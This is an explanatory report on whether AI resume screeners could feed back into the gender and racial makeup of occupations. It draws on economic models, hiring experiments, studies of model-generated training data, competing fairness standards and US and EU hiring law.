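In an online experiment for *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (2026), Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke had participants write a job application and then decide whether to submit it to each of four evaluators: a person, ChatGPT, a person advised by ChatGPT, and ChatGPT advised by a person. Participants who applied competed for a high payoff instead of taking a safe alternative. When ChatGPT evaluated alone, application rates were 4.6 percentage points lower for women and 3.2 points lower for men than when a person evaluated alone. Rates were also lower when one advised the other.

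The people who withdrew were mainly those who had avoided competition in an earlier task. Women in this group applied least often, but they received the strongest evaluations of any group from ChatGPT alone, so the screener in this experiment would have helped them if they had applied.

The extra deterrence of women is small. If we assume that half of each sex would otherwise have applied, this deterrence would multiply the selection ratio by 0.97. In the occupation with 5 percent women, women's share would settle at 4.4 percent instead of 4.5 percent.

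In the field experiment by Avery and colleagues, AI evaluation raised women's share of completed applications from 22 to 29 percent. If applicants to the mostly male occupation reacted as strongly, women's share of its workforce would rise to about 6.4 percent, even though the screener put them at a disadvantage. The estimate is imprecise, but it shows that applicants' reaction could easily outweigh the screener's bias.

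The experiments differed in ways that could explain the conflict. Avery and colleagues studied people seeking a real tech job before ChatGPT came out, each of whom knew of only one kind of evaluator. Irlenbusch and colleagues asked every participant about all four arrangements, which may have drawn attention to the contrast. Industry could also matter. In a separate survey by Avery and colleagues, men in technical fields were more positive than other men about applying to jobs that used AI, so AI might deter men more outside tech.

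Neither experiment measured *k*. A one-time reaction to AI changes the level at which the workforce settles, but it creates a runaway loop only if applicants also respond to the changed workforce.

### How many employers use the same screener

If only a fraction *f* of hiring goes through the biased screener, and each person applies to a single employer, women's share of hires is the weighted average *fh* + (1 − *f*)*a*. Among US organizations, 27 percent told SHRM they used AI for recruiting. If *f* were 27 percent, the occupation with 5 percent women and a fixed pool would settle at 4.9 percent women. Bone and colleagues cite UK surveys in which 62 percent of companies used AI for hiring, and setting *f* to that figure would give 4.7 percent women. Both results probably overstate the effect, since many of these employers don't let a language model reject anyone.

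Applying to several employers further reduces the effect of the bias, as long as the decisions are independent. Suppose everyone applies to four employers that each pass 50 percent of men and 45.2 percent of women. Then 93.8 percent of men and 91.0 percent of women pass at least once, and the ratio rises from 0.904 to 0.97. If all four employers use one model that always makes the same decision about an applicant, applying to more than one doesn't help, and the ratio stays at 0.904. If only two of the four use the model and the others treat men and women equally, the ratio is about 0.99 whether or not the model's two decisions are always identical. Repeated rejection of the same applicants therefore affects the workforce most when nearly every employer uses the same screener. Not everyone who passes a screen gets a job, so the true reduction in bias is probably smaller than these ratios suggest.

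Bone and colleagues worry that a shared model would spread one set of biases across the whole market. When each firm has its own biases, people rejected by one can find the same work at another, so firms may become more segregated while the occupation as a whole hardly changes.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

The calculation treats men and women as equally qualified forever. Economists have long studied what happens if people who expect unfair treatment stop preparing for a job. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) presents the best-known model, which has two groups with the same distribution of training costs. Workers decide whether to train for a better job. Employers can't see who has trained, but they see each worker's group and a noisy test result. They set each group's passing standard based on the share of that group they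 believe is qualified.

A belief π is self-confirming if the standard it leads to, *s*(π), makes exactly that share of the group train:

π = *G*(*β*(*s*(π)))

Here *β* is the expected benefit of training when workers face that standard, and *G* gives the share of workers whose training costs less than the benefit. The equation can have several solutions, so employers can hold different beliefs about two identical groups and be right about both.

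Suppose the test can return a pass, an unclear result or a fail. Qualified workers get an unclear result 60 percent of the time and otherwise pass, while unqualified workers get an unclear result 20 percent of the time and otherwise fail. An employer gives the better job to anyone at least 80 percent likely to be qualified. Training costs are spread evenly between zero and the full value of the job.

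If employers believe that 80 percent of a group is qualified, a worker with an unclear result still has a 92 percent chance of being qualified, so they accept the worker. Training then raises a worker's chance of getting the job from 20 to 100 percent, which makes training worthwhile for 80 percent of the group, as employers believed. If employers believe that only 40 percent of the other group is qualified, a worker with an unclear result has a 67 percent chance of being qualified, so they reject the worker. Training then raises a worker's chance of getting the job from 0 to 40 percent, and only 40 percent of the group trains, which also matches what employers believed.

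No single employer can break this pattern, even one that understands it, because workers don't know which employer they will meet, so they train to meet the standard they expect from employers in general. But if most employers used the same language model, its developer could change the standard for nearly all of them at once, for better or worse.

Language models also differ from the employers in Coate and Loury's model, whose beliefs have to match their experience. A language model can keep a mistaken preference however its past choices turn out. This may change as employers give models a record of earlier outcomes. SocialTalent's *AI Doesn’t Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones* describes a hiring simulation with invented groups of applicants, run by researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago. After one applicant's bad outcome, a language model began steering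 every other member of that applicant's group away from medicine. A recruiter that stops hiring a group's members for a job also stops collecting evidence that could correct the mistake. SocialTalent's account doesn't show how often such steering happened, and the simulation had no applicants who could respond by training less.

### Whether a temporary constraint can end the loop

Coate and Loury also considered a government rule requiring employers to assign both groups to the better job at equal rates. The rule eliminates the stereotype if raising the standard always lowers the share of workers who get the job, even after workers adjust their training. As a rough guide, this holds when the test is a poor measure of training, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best incentives.

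Otherwise the rule can backfire. Employers who still believe that a group is less qualified may comply by lowering the standard for that group so far that its members can expect the job without training. The belief then remains correct, and the rule can never be lifted without losing the gains. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. It may be less of a danger in practice than in theory. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) tested the model in a laboratory in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*. They easily reproduced the outcome in which the stereotype disappears, but could not reproduce the patronizing one because participants trained more than the theory predicted.

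Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, reach a more optimistic result. Workers in their model first need an entry-level job, and employers must hire each group for those jobs in proportion to its population. For later jobs, employers choose freely based on each worker's record. Under this rule, the market has a single stable outcome in which both groups do equally well, and the rule eventually stops affecting anyone's choices.

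The result depends on the assumptions that both groups have the same distribution of ability and that training costs less for members of a group whose earlier workers did well. Early successes therefore lower the cost of training for the next generation, and the loop that had preserved the gap starts to close it. Patronizing is also less of a problem here, because employers can see how much each applicant has invested in training and can require a specific amount.

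Without the rule, hiring that ignores group membership can preserve the gap indefinitely, because the group with the worse reputation still finds training more expensive. A resume screener can do the same, because a selection ratio of exactly 1 keeps the makeup of the workforce in line with that of the applicants but does not change the reasons so few members of a group apply or qualify.

### When repeated retraining settles

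Computer scientists have studied a related loop in which a model's predictions change the data used to retrain it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped create would produce the same model.

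In one of their examples, a feature *X* is either +1 or −1, and the chance of some outcome is 1/2 + *μX* + *εθX*. Here *μ* is the feature's real effect, *θ* is the effect the current model predicts, and *ε* is how strongly predictions influence outcomes. Retraining to minimize squared error replaces *θ* with *μ* + *εθ*. If *μ* is 0.1 and *ε* is 0.2, successive models predict effects of 0.1, 0.12 and 0.124, approaching *μ*/(1 − *ε*), or 0.125, which is a quarter larger than the original effect.

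Their general theorem has the same form. Here *ε* measures how far the data move when the model's parameters change, *β* how abruptly the slope of the training loss can change, and *γ* how strongly the loss curves upward around its minimum. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this number is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model. If it is 1 or more, or if the loss lacks the required smoothness or curvature, retraining may never converge. In the applicant calculation, *rk* plays the same role, because the loop settles when each round of feedback is smaller than the one before.

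Stability says nothing about fairness. A stable model can correctly predict a disadvantage that its own predictions create, as the bank's might.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to resume screening. Language models don't have the bowl-shaped loss it requires, and developers train them on far more than the results of the models' own hiring decisions. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, whereas a workforce changes slowly and depends on past hiring.

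Newer work loosens some of these conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that keep updating a model reach a form of stability without the curvature requirement, though what is stable is a random mixture of all the models deployed rather than one final model. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), this result holds however the data respond, but getting close to stability this way can take very many deployments. If each deployment had to last long enough to change an occupation's workforce, the process could take many decades.

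### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

Two recent simulations show that the outcome depends heavily on whether a group's lead gives it a further advantage. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2025) model two identical groups competing for scarce places in a program such as a college, and note that the model also applies to employment. People who get a place are likely to be strong candidates in the next generation. Selection is always fair, in that equally strong candidates have the same chance whatever their group.

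If nothing else favors the leading group, gaps between the groups disappear on average, but chance keeps reopening them, especially in small populations. When there were places for 10 percent of people and each group had about 100 members, the largest gap over 100 generations was typically about half the maximum possible. A small occupation could therefore become noticeably unequal without any bias, which is another reason not to infer a screener's effect from the makeup of the workforce.

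If the leading group gets a small advantage, for example because its members help each other find opportunities, the lead that chance created becomes permanent. In one version of the model, with places for 30 percent of people and a 90 percent success rate for those admitted, the trailing group ends up with no places if the advantage raises the leading group's chance of success by 15 percentage points or more. In a more detailed simulation with continuous ability scores, a small advantage gave the leading group about 60 percent of the places on average. A screener that favored whichever group already predominated would give that group a similar advantage, although Pokharel and colleagues did not model one.

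*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) instead simulates a loop that runs through a model's training data. In each round, the researchers trained the model on 3,600 unbiased real examples and an equal number of biased examples written by a model. Over successive rounds, the model recommended fewer Arabic candidates and more Spanish ones for hiring, and its salary recommendations rose for men and fell for women. But the researchers added the biased examples deliberately, and the simulation did not include a workforce that changed with the model's recommendations and shaped the next round's data. The simulation shows that bias can accumulate when it keeps entering the training data, but it does not test whether a change of half a percentage point in who does a job would ever show up in that data.

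## Does a changed workforce reach the next model?

A change in who does a job can reach a later model in two ways. An employer can retrain its screener on the people it has hired, or a developer can train a new language model on text that describes the changed occupation. The first way is faster and better documented, but most of the evidence concerns other kinds of software.

### Retraining on an employer's own hires

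The best-known example is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) recounts that the tool penalized resumes containing the term "women", as in the captain of a women's crew team. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained the tool on ten years of resumes, most of them from men. Amazon edited the program to ignore such terms but could not rule out that it would find substitutes for them.

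The Amazon case shows past applications shaping a model. A feedback loop also requires the model to change Amazon's workforce and then learn from the result, which this case doesn't show.

A screener that learns from past hires also lacks data on how rejected applicants would have done, because employers never find out. Li and colleagues studied this with 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95 percent of applicants based on the resume alone, so only about one application in twenty had any later outcome.

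Developers can work around the missing outcomes by training a model to predict whom recruiters would interview, or by treating everyone without an interview as a failure. Both methods teach the model to copy the recruiters' mistakes. Li and colleagues instead trained their model to predict whether the company would hire an applicant, using only applicants who had been interviewed. That avoids counting people as failures because they weren't interviewed, but the model still learns little about the kinds of applicants recruiters seldom interviewed.

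Suppose an employer has interviewed 1,000 people from a familiar background and hired 100, and has interviewed 20 people from an unfamiliar background and hired one. A model that uses these rates predicts a 10 percent chance of hire for interviewees from the first group and 5 percent for those from the second. If the first group has enough applicants to fill every interview slot, the employer never interviews anyone else, and the 5 percent estimate doesn't change even if the true rate is 15 percent.

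An exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty. In a simplified version, it ranks each group by the top of a 95 percent confidence interval:

familiar group: 10% + 1.96 × 0.95% ≈ 11.9%

unfamiliar group: 5% + 1.96 × 4.87% ≈ 14.6%

The unfamiliar applicants now rank first. If their true rate is 15 percent, another 80 interviews would bring the total to about 13 hires in 100 interviews, and the group would rank first even without a bonus. If the true rate is 5 percent, the total would be about 5 in 100, the top of the interval would fall to 9.3 percent, and the model would rank the familiar group first again.

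Li and colleagues applied the same idea to individual applicants, giving a larger bonus to those whose combination of education, experience and demographics was rare in the training data. They trained an ordinary model and an exploring one on applications from 2016 and 2017, then ran both on the next 16 months of applications, adding new outcomes after every 100 applicants. The third column below shows the interview rate of Black and Hispanic applicants, who made up 13 percent of the pool, divided by the rate for everyone else.

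| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Selection ratio | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 0.69 | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 0.29 | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 2.15 | 27% |

Compared with the recruiters, both models picked people whom the company was far more likely to hire, and both picked more women. But the ordinary model cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. Over the 2,275 interviews the company held in this period, it would have selected about 96 Black or Hispanic applicants, compared with about 550 for the exploring model, so its successor would have had far fewer of these applicants' interview results to train on.

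As with the pymetrics records, these ratios don't isolate the effect of race. The 4.2 percent figure also covers the whole period, so it doesn't show whether the share fell with each retraining, as it would if the loop were getting worse.

Another limitation of the simulation is that the models could learn only about applicants whom the recruiters had also interviewed. If the exploring model selected 50 theater majors and the recruiters had interviewed five, it could learn only from those five. In live use it would learn faster, so its bonuses would shrink sooner. Li and colleagues acknowledge that any gain in diversity from the bonuses would not last if the newly chosen applicants turned out to be weaker.

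Neither model was a language model, and neither was the pymetrics software, which also learned from current employees. A general-purpose chatbot normally screens without any hiring history, so a change in the employer's workforce does not directly affect its choices. It can if the employer fine-tunes the model on its own hires or puts examples of successful employees in the prompt. A small change in the workforce could then matter a great deal, because each person in a set of 50 employees is 2 percent of the data.

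### What text records about an occupation

The indirect route works only if writing about an occupation reflects who works in it. Older research on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, suggests that it does. In *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-Like Biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) measured how closely the names of 50 occupations were associated with words for women. The strength of this association had a correlation of about 0.9 with the share of women in each occupation.

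In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2018), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues used separate embeddings of text from each decade of the twentieth century and found that gender and ethnic associations shifted along with census figures. This is good evidence that a large change in a workforce eventually shows up in text. However, a developer today trains one model on text from many periods.

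Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves a lot of scatter. If women's share varies between occupations with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an estimate based on the word associations would typically be off by about 13 points:

30 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 13

A screening gap that moves the share by half a point would be very hard to find in that.

Text can also be wrong about a workforce in a consistent direction. Guilbeault and colleagues (2025) found that online images, videos and language models all portrayed women as younger than men in the same occupations, although US census data showed no systematic age difference. If text can misstate the ages of a workforce for years, it may not promptly reflect a change in its gender balance.

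Current models also exaggerate demographic imbalances in occupations. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), an audit of hiring systems in India, asked four models to generate names for people in various occupations. The table gives the percentage of women's names for two medical specialties. It also gives the average percentage of surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the Indian constitution protects because of historical disadvantage.

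| Model | Women, orthopedic surgeons | Women, obstetricians and gynecologists | Scheduled Caste or Tribe surnames |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.24 | 99.97 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.13 | 99.36 | 9.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0.00 | 91.13 | 10.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.06 | 98.58 | 11.3 |

The protected groups make up about 29 percent of India's population, but Roy and colleagues don't give their share of each occupation, so the last column can't show how far the models depart from the actual workforce. The gender figures are so close to 0 and 100 percent that they must overstate any ordinary imbalance. A model that already writes orthopedic surgeons as men 99.8 percent of the time can increase that figure by almost nothing if the real share of men rises slightly.

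The caste skew did not appear when the same four models screened resumes. Roy and colleagues put 80 different names on each resume and found no significant link between surname type and the applicant's score or chance of being shortlisted. In a parallel test with names common in the United States, three models again showed no significant differences between groups, but Nemotron showed 29.

Nemotron had generated no women's names for orthopedic surgeons, yet it gave the same orthopedic surgeon's resume a median score of 85 with South Asian women's names and 78 with Hispanic men's. Race and gender both changed in that comparison, so it can't show that the model prefers women. But it is another sign that a model's portrayal of an occupation is a poor guide to how it screens resumes.

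### Models trained on the output of other models

Models also write some of the text that developers collect for training. As that share grows, one model's exaggerated picture of who works in an occupation could enter the next model's training data, even if the workforce never changes.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, explain when this feedback amplifies bias. Suppose two thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of photographs are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the likelier answer will label everyone a nurse, and if its labels are added to the training data, the share labeled as doctors will gradually shrink. A model that answers "nurse" two thirds of the time will preserve the original proportions.

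How far the exaggeration can grow depends on how much new data still comes from people. Let *h* be that fraction, and suppose each round of training makes the model's output more skewed than its data by an amount *δ*. If the skew in the data settles at *x* above the human level, then:

*x* = (1 − *h*)(*x* + *δ*)

The model's own output is therefore skewed by *x* + *δ* = *δ*/*h*, which matches the upper limit that Taori and Hashimoto prove. If people supply 20 percent of new data, the exaggeration can reach five times its initial size. It can double if they supply half, and grow by about a tenth if they supply 90 percent.

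In one experiment, researchers trained a model to label people and activities in photographs. For activities in which 60 to 80 percent of the people in the data were women (about 70 percent on average), the first model, trained only on human labels, labeled 90 percent of the people as women. After 16 rounds of retraining, the figure was 95 percent when models supplied half of the new labels and 97 percent when they supplied four fifths. For activities that mostly showed men, the labels shifted further toward men in the same way. Ordinary training therefore caused 20 points of the exaggeration, and the feedback added only 5 to 7 more, though it could have added at most 10 because the share cannot exceed 100 percent.

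That model labeled images, but Taori and Hashimoto also tested a language model, GPT-2. They measured toxic and repetitive writing rather than gender or jobs. When the model picked words at random, weighted by probability, the share of toxic passages stayed at 14.5 percent through 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable passage, toxicity fell to 11.5 percent, while the average number of quotation marks, their measure of repetition, rose from 2.5 to 5.7. That increase exceeded the theoretical limit, which relies on a condition that language models may not meet.

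Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, studied fairness across longer chains of models, again with images only. In one setup, each classifier learned from labels the previous classifier had assigned. On two sets of colored digits, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percent over 40 generations and the gaps between groups widened. In another, each image generator also learned from the previous generator's pictures. With a set of celebrity faces, the minority group eventually vanished from the output.

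The chains did not always drift toward the largest group. One digit generator ended up producing shapes like an 8, and only for that reason did the category containing 8 grow. A generator trained on a different set of faces produced worse and worse pictures but kept its balance of groups. Mixing in an equal amount of real data slowed the decline, which is consistent with the limit from Taori and Hashimoto. Wyllie and colleagues also found that a classifier looked almost perfectly accurate and fair when compared with its immediate predecessor, because both had drifted together. An auditor would need the original data to notice the drift.

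In the most relevant experiment, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, 2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 real biographies from 28 professions. For five rounds, they then had it write new biographies and trained on those. The model wrote some by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real biography and others after being shown three complete examples. In "continued" runs, the researchers trained the latest model further each round, while in "restarted" runs they went back to an earlier version and trained it on the newest text.

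The study measured bias by giving the model a real biography and two professions, such as attorney and paralegal, and asking which was right. It then calculated the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies for each profession. The root mean square of these differences was 13.2 percentage points after the model was trained on the real biographies.

| Training text | Model | Highest gap | Gap after the last round |
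|---|---|---|---|
| Real biographies only | Continued | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Continuations of real openings | Continued | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Written from three examples | Continued | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Continuations of real openings | Restarted | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Written from three examples | Restarted | 19.7 | 18.9 |

In the first row, the control, repeated training on human text did not widen the gap. In the second row, the model became much worse at recognizing people whose gender was unusual for their profession. Its accuracy for male nurses went from 9 points below its accuracy for female nurses to 43 points below. For attorneys, the gap in favor of men grew from 21 to 49 points, so the model increasingly mistook women attorneys for paralegals.

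Proskurina and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent, but one of the four runs ended with about the same gap it started with. That model was breaking down by then, and its score on a general-knowledge test had fallen from 42 to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing on four-choice questions. In the run with the largest final gap, the gap shrank for some professions, including interior designers, for whom it fell from 30 to 21 points.

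This is fairly good evidence that a language model can strengthen its own occupational stereotypes. But the model was tiny by current standards, trained only on its own biographies in each round, and was tested on identifying professions rather than choosing applicants. The effect would probably be weaker if a developer mixed model-written text with a large amount of human text.

### Whether hiring can close the loop

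In *When AI Met Gender*, a King's College London report, Seo and Chung write that AI trained on existing data can amplify gender bias and create a "self-reinforcing vicious cycle". They present this as theory, not as a measured result. Each step in the cycle has some support. Text has shifted with large changes in the workforce, some models favor whichever group predominates in an occupation, and training on model output can strengthen stereotypes.

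The difficulty is the size of the effect. Take the occupation from the earlier calculation in which women were 5 percent of workers and a screener passed them at a rate 4.8 points below men's. With a fixed applicant pool, their share of the workforce eventually fell to about 4.5 percent. Suppose that the screener's gap runs in a straight line from 4.8 points against women where they hold 5 percent of jobs to 4.8 points in their favor where they hold 90 percent. Each percentage point of workforce share then changes the gap by:

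9.6 / 85 ≈ 0.11 points

If the next model learned the new share perfectly, its gap would grow from 4.8 to about 4.86 points. That would lower women's share again, but by only about a hundredth as much as the first time, so the loop would settle almost at once.

In practice, the next model would only partly learn the new share, because most of its training text would describe the occupation as it was before the change. If a tenth of the relevant text came from after the change, the gap would grow only to about 4.806 points. Post-training can shift a model's preferences by several points between releases, so it could easily outweigh a difference that small.

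This estimate takes its slope from differences between occupations. Changing the training text about a single occupation might have a larger or smaller effect. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on text that differs only in the gender of the workers it describes. The estimate would also be too low for an occupation whose workforce changed a lot. If women's share fell by 20 points, the same slope would give a change of more than 2 points in the gap. A screener could contribute to such a fall if applicants also stayed away, but the fall would take decades, and many other things would change who does the job in that time.

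### Text that changes without any change in hiring

Model-written text could alter what later models learn much sooner than hiring could. Suppose women are 15 percent of engineers and human writing reflects this accurately. If models write a fifth of new text about engineers, and make only 5 percent of the engineers in it women, the share of women in new text falls to 13 percent:

0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 13%

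That two-point drop is about four times the change in the workforce in the previous example, and it needs no employer to reject anyone.

The example applies to invented people, such as those in stories, training materials and the sample resumes that Armstrong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write. When a real applicant uses a model to write a resume, the applicant's gender stays the same and only the description changes. The Bocconi team found that models described women as friendly and helpful to colleagues more often than men. If people publish profiles with that wording, later models could learn a stronger link between women and supportive work even though women hold the same jobs as before. Online profiles are probably a more important source than resumes, most of which never become public.

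Model-written text would not necessarily reinforce the old pattern. After post-training, Olmo 3 made more of the workers in its stories women. Later models trained on such text could overestimate the share of women in many occupations.

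## What a fair screener should do, and whether the remedies work

Many recent models favor women's names, and some favor Black names. People can agree on those measurements and still disagree about whether they show a fault, because they want different things from a screener. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, distinguishes supporters of individual fairness, who want a system to treat people alike regardless of group, from supporters of group fairness, who accept treating people differently if groups then fare more equally. Group fairness can mean several incompatible things in hiring, so this section separates four standards.

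### Four standards

A *name-blind* screener gives the same answer whatever name is on the application. Defenders of this standard argue that a name is no evidence of whether someone can do the job. They add that jobs go to individuals, not groups, so an unfair advantage for one woman doesn't make up for an unfair rejection of another. Anyone with access to the model can also easily test whether it meets the standard by changing the name and running it again.

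An *equal-rates* screener advances each group at about the same rate. Its defenders doubt that resumes measure ability well enough to justify large differences in those rates, since an unbroken work history or a famous employer partly reflects opportunity. If a crude first filter passes one group much less often, they suspect that the filter is flawed before they suspect that the group is less able. They want whoever chose the filter to justify it, even without proof of a discriminatory motive.

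A *proportional* screener produces a shortlist with the same makeup as the current applicant pool or workforce. Matching the applicant pool is the same as selecting every group at the same rate, so only matching the workforce is a separate standard. The best defense of that standard is that the current workforce is some evidence of who trains for the work and stays in it, and that a software vendor has no mandate to change who does a job.

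A *corrective* screener favors groups that employers kept out. Its defenders argue that past exclusion still affects who applies, what their resumes contain and what employers expect, so equal treatment now would prolong the effects of that exclusion. The economic models of Coate and Loury and of Hu and Chen give this argument some support, because in both, a temporary rule can end a self-confirming gap under certain conditions.

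### One applicant pool, four shortlists

Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply for jobs in an occupation where women are 10 percent of the workforce. Employers can advance 200 people. If they judge the resumes without names, they find strong ones from 170 men and 30 women. For the corrective standard, suppose the employers aim for a shortlist with 30 percent women.

| Standard | Women advanced | Men advanced | Selection ratio, women to men | Women's workforce share after 10 years | Eventually |
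|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-blind | 30 | 170 | 0.71 | 13.3% | 15% |
| Equal rates | 40 | 160 | 1.00 | 16.5% | 20% |
| Proportional to workforce | 20 | 180 | 0.44 | 10% | 10% |
| Corrective | 60 | 140 | 1.71 | 23.0% | 30% |

The last two columns assume that interviewers treat everyone on the shortlist alike, that employers refill 10 percent of jobs a year, and that the applicant pool stays the same.

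The name-blind shortlist contains every strong applicant but fails the four-fifths rule. To pass, it would need to include 34 women, so four strong men would lose their places to women with weaker resumes. Ten strong men would lose their places under fully equal rates, and 30 would under the corrective target. That target would also fail the four-fifths rule in the other direction, because men's selection rate would be 0.58 times women's. Matching the workforce would turn away ten strong women in favor of men with weaker resumes.

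The name-blind and equal-rates standards conflict here because 21 percent of the men have strong resumes but only 15 percent of the women do. In a name experiment both groups have the same resumes, so a model can meet both standards at once. A model can therefore pass a name experiment and still select women at 0.71 times the rate of men among real applicants.

A more accurate model would not necessarily resolve the conflict. Suppose a screener advances 80 percent of strong applicants and 10 percent of the rest, for men and women alike. It then advances 199 men, of whom 136 are strong, and 41 women, of whom 24 are strong. A man on the shortlist has a 68 percent chance of being strong and a woman has a 59 percent chance, so an interviewer who noticed this might start to trust women's applications less. If *p* is the share of a group that is strong, then:

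odds that an advanced applicant is strong = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (share of strong applicants advanced / share of others advanced)

When *p* differs between groups, the odds must differ too, unless the screener treats strong applicants or weak applicants differently depending on their group. Rozado describes this as a conflict between equal false positive rates (the share of weak applicants advanced) and equal precision (the share of advanced applicants who are strong). An imperfect screener can equalize both, but only by missing a larger share of the strong applicants in one group.

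The standards also lead to different workforces. The name-blind screener raises women's share in this example, because women make up more of the strong applicants than of the current staff. The proportional screener keeps their share at 10 percent however good the applicants are, and if the share fell by chance, the lower figure would become the new target. The corrective screener raises women's share until it reaches a target, so somebody has to decide what the target is and when to drop it.

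Employers can also change the applicant pool. If 400 women applied instead of 200, and 15 percent of them were strong, women would be 60 of the 230 strong applicants. A name-blind shortlist would then be about 26 percent women.

### When a preference for Black or female names is a fault

A model that favors Black or women's names fails the name-blind standard in the same way as one that favors White or men's names, because each advances one applicant over another who sent the same resume.

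A defender of the corrective standard could argue that the employers Kline and colleagues tested contacted Black-named applicants less often, so a model that favors those applicants offsets some of that disadvantage. This is reasonable, but it applies only to groups that employers kept out, and only in the occupations where they did so. In Rozado's resume comparisons, the models favored women in nearly all of 70 professions, and women are unlikely to need help entering all of them. The models that the Bocconi team tested scored women lowest in the occupations with the fewest women, which is the opposite of what a corrective standard calls for.

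Unlike with a deliberate policy, nobody chose the size of a preference left over from post-training, gave a reason for it or is accountable for it, and the developer's next release may reverse it. The corrective standard can therefore justify the direction of some of these preferences more easily than it can justify relying on them.

Whether a small preference for women helps meet the equal-rates standard depends on the applicants. It would bring the selection ratio in the example closer to 1, but would move the ratio further from 1 in an occupation where women already passed more often.

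### What US law requires

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and it allows two kinds of claim. One is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of one of these traits. The ban on it is close to the name-blind standard and protects everyone. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups need no extra evidence to bring such a claim. A White man whom a model rejected because of his name could sue on the same terms as a Black woman, though either would struggle to prove intent if nobody at the company knew how the model behaved.

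Disparate impact occurs when an employer uses a practice that looks neutral but selects a protected group at a substantially lower rate. This standard is weaker than requiring equal rates, because the employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. In the example, the employer might have to defend its criteria because the ratio is 0.71, but it wouldn't have to advance ten more women.

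The employer also could not lower the cutoff for women, because Title VII has barred employers since 1991 from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, by race or sex. Nor does the statute require preferences to correct an imbalance in the workforce. In 1979 and 1987 the Supreme Court upheld voluntary affirmative action plans in jobs with marked imbalances, but a preference that an employer never chose, and may not know about, is not such a plan. It is also uncertain how far those decisions still apply.

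Federal enforcement has moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. A year earlier, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had filed a brief supporting the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* (Seyfarth, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). Applicants can still sue, because an executive order can't repeal a statute, and *Mobley* has continued without the government's help.

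### Audit laws in New York and high-risk rules in Europe

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and the employer publishes the results. Gaebler and colleagues point out that the law does not require employers to act on a disparity, and that employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. They cite a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

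*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day and reports that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 criticized the city's enforcement. It also describes a Connecticut law, in force since October 2026, that stops employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers of this software will have to manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the software and tell applicants that it is in use. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed during 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027. The Act doesn't set a selection ratio,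 so a developer could comply without deciding which of the four standards its screener should meet.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday. According to Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its software and was rejected each time, at least once within hours. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims continue.

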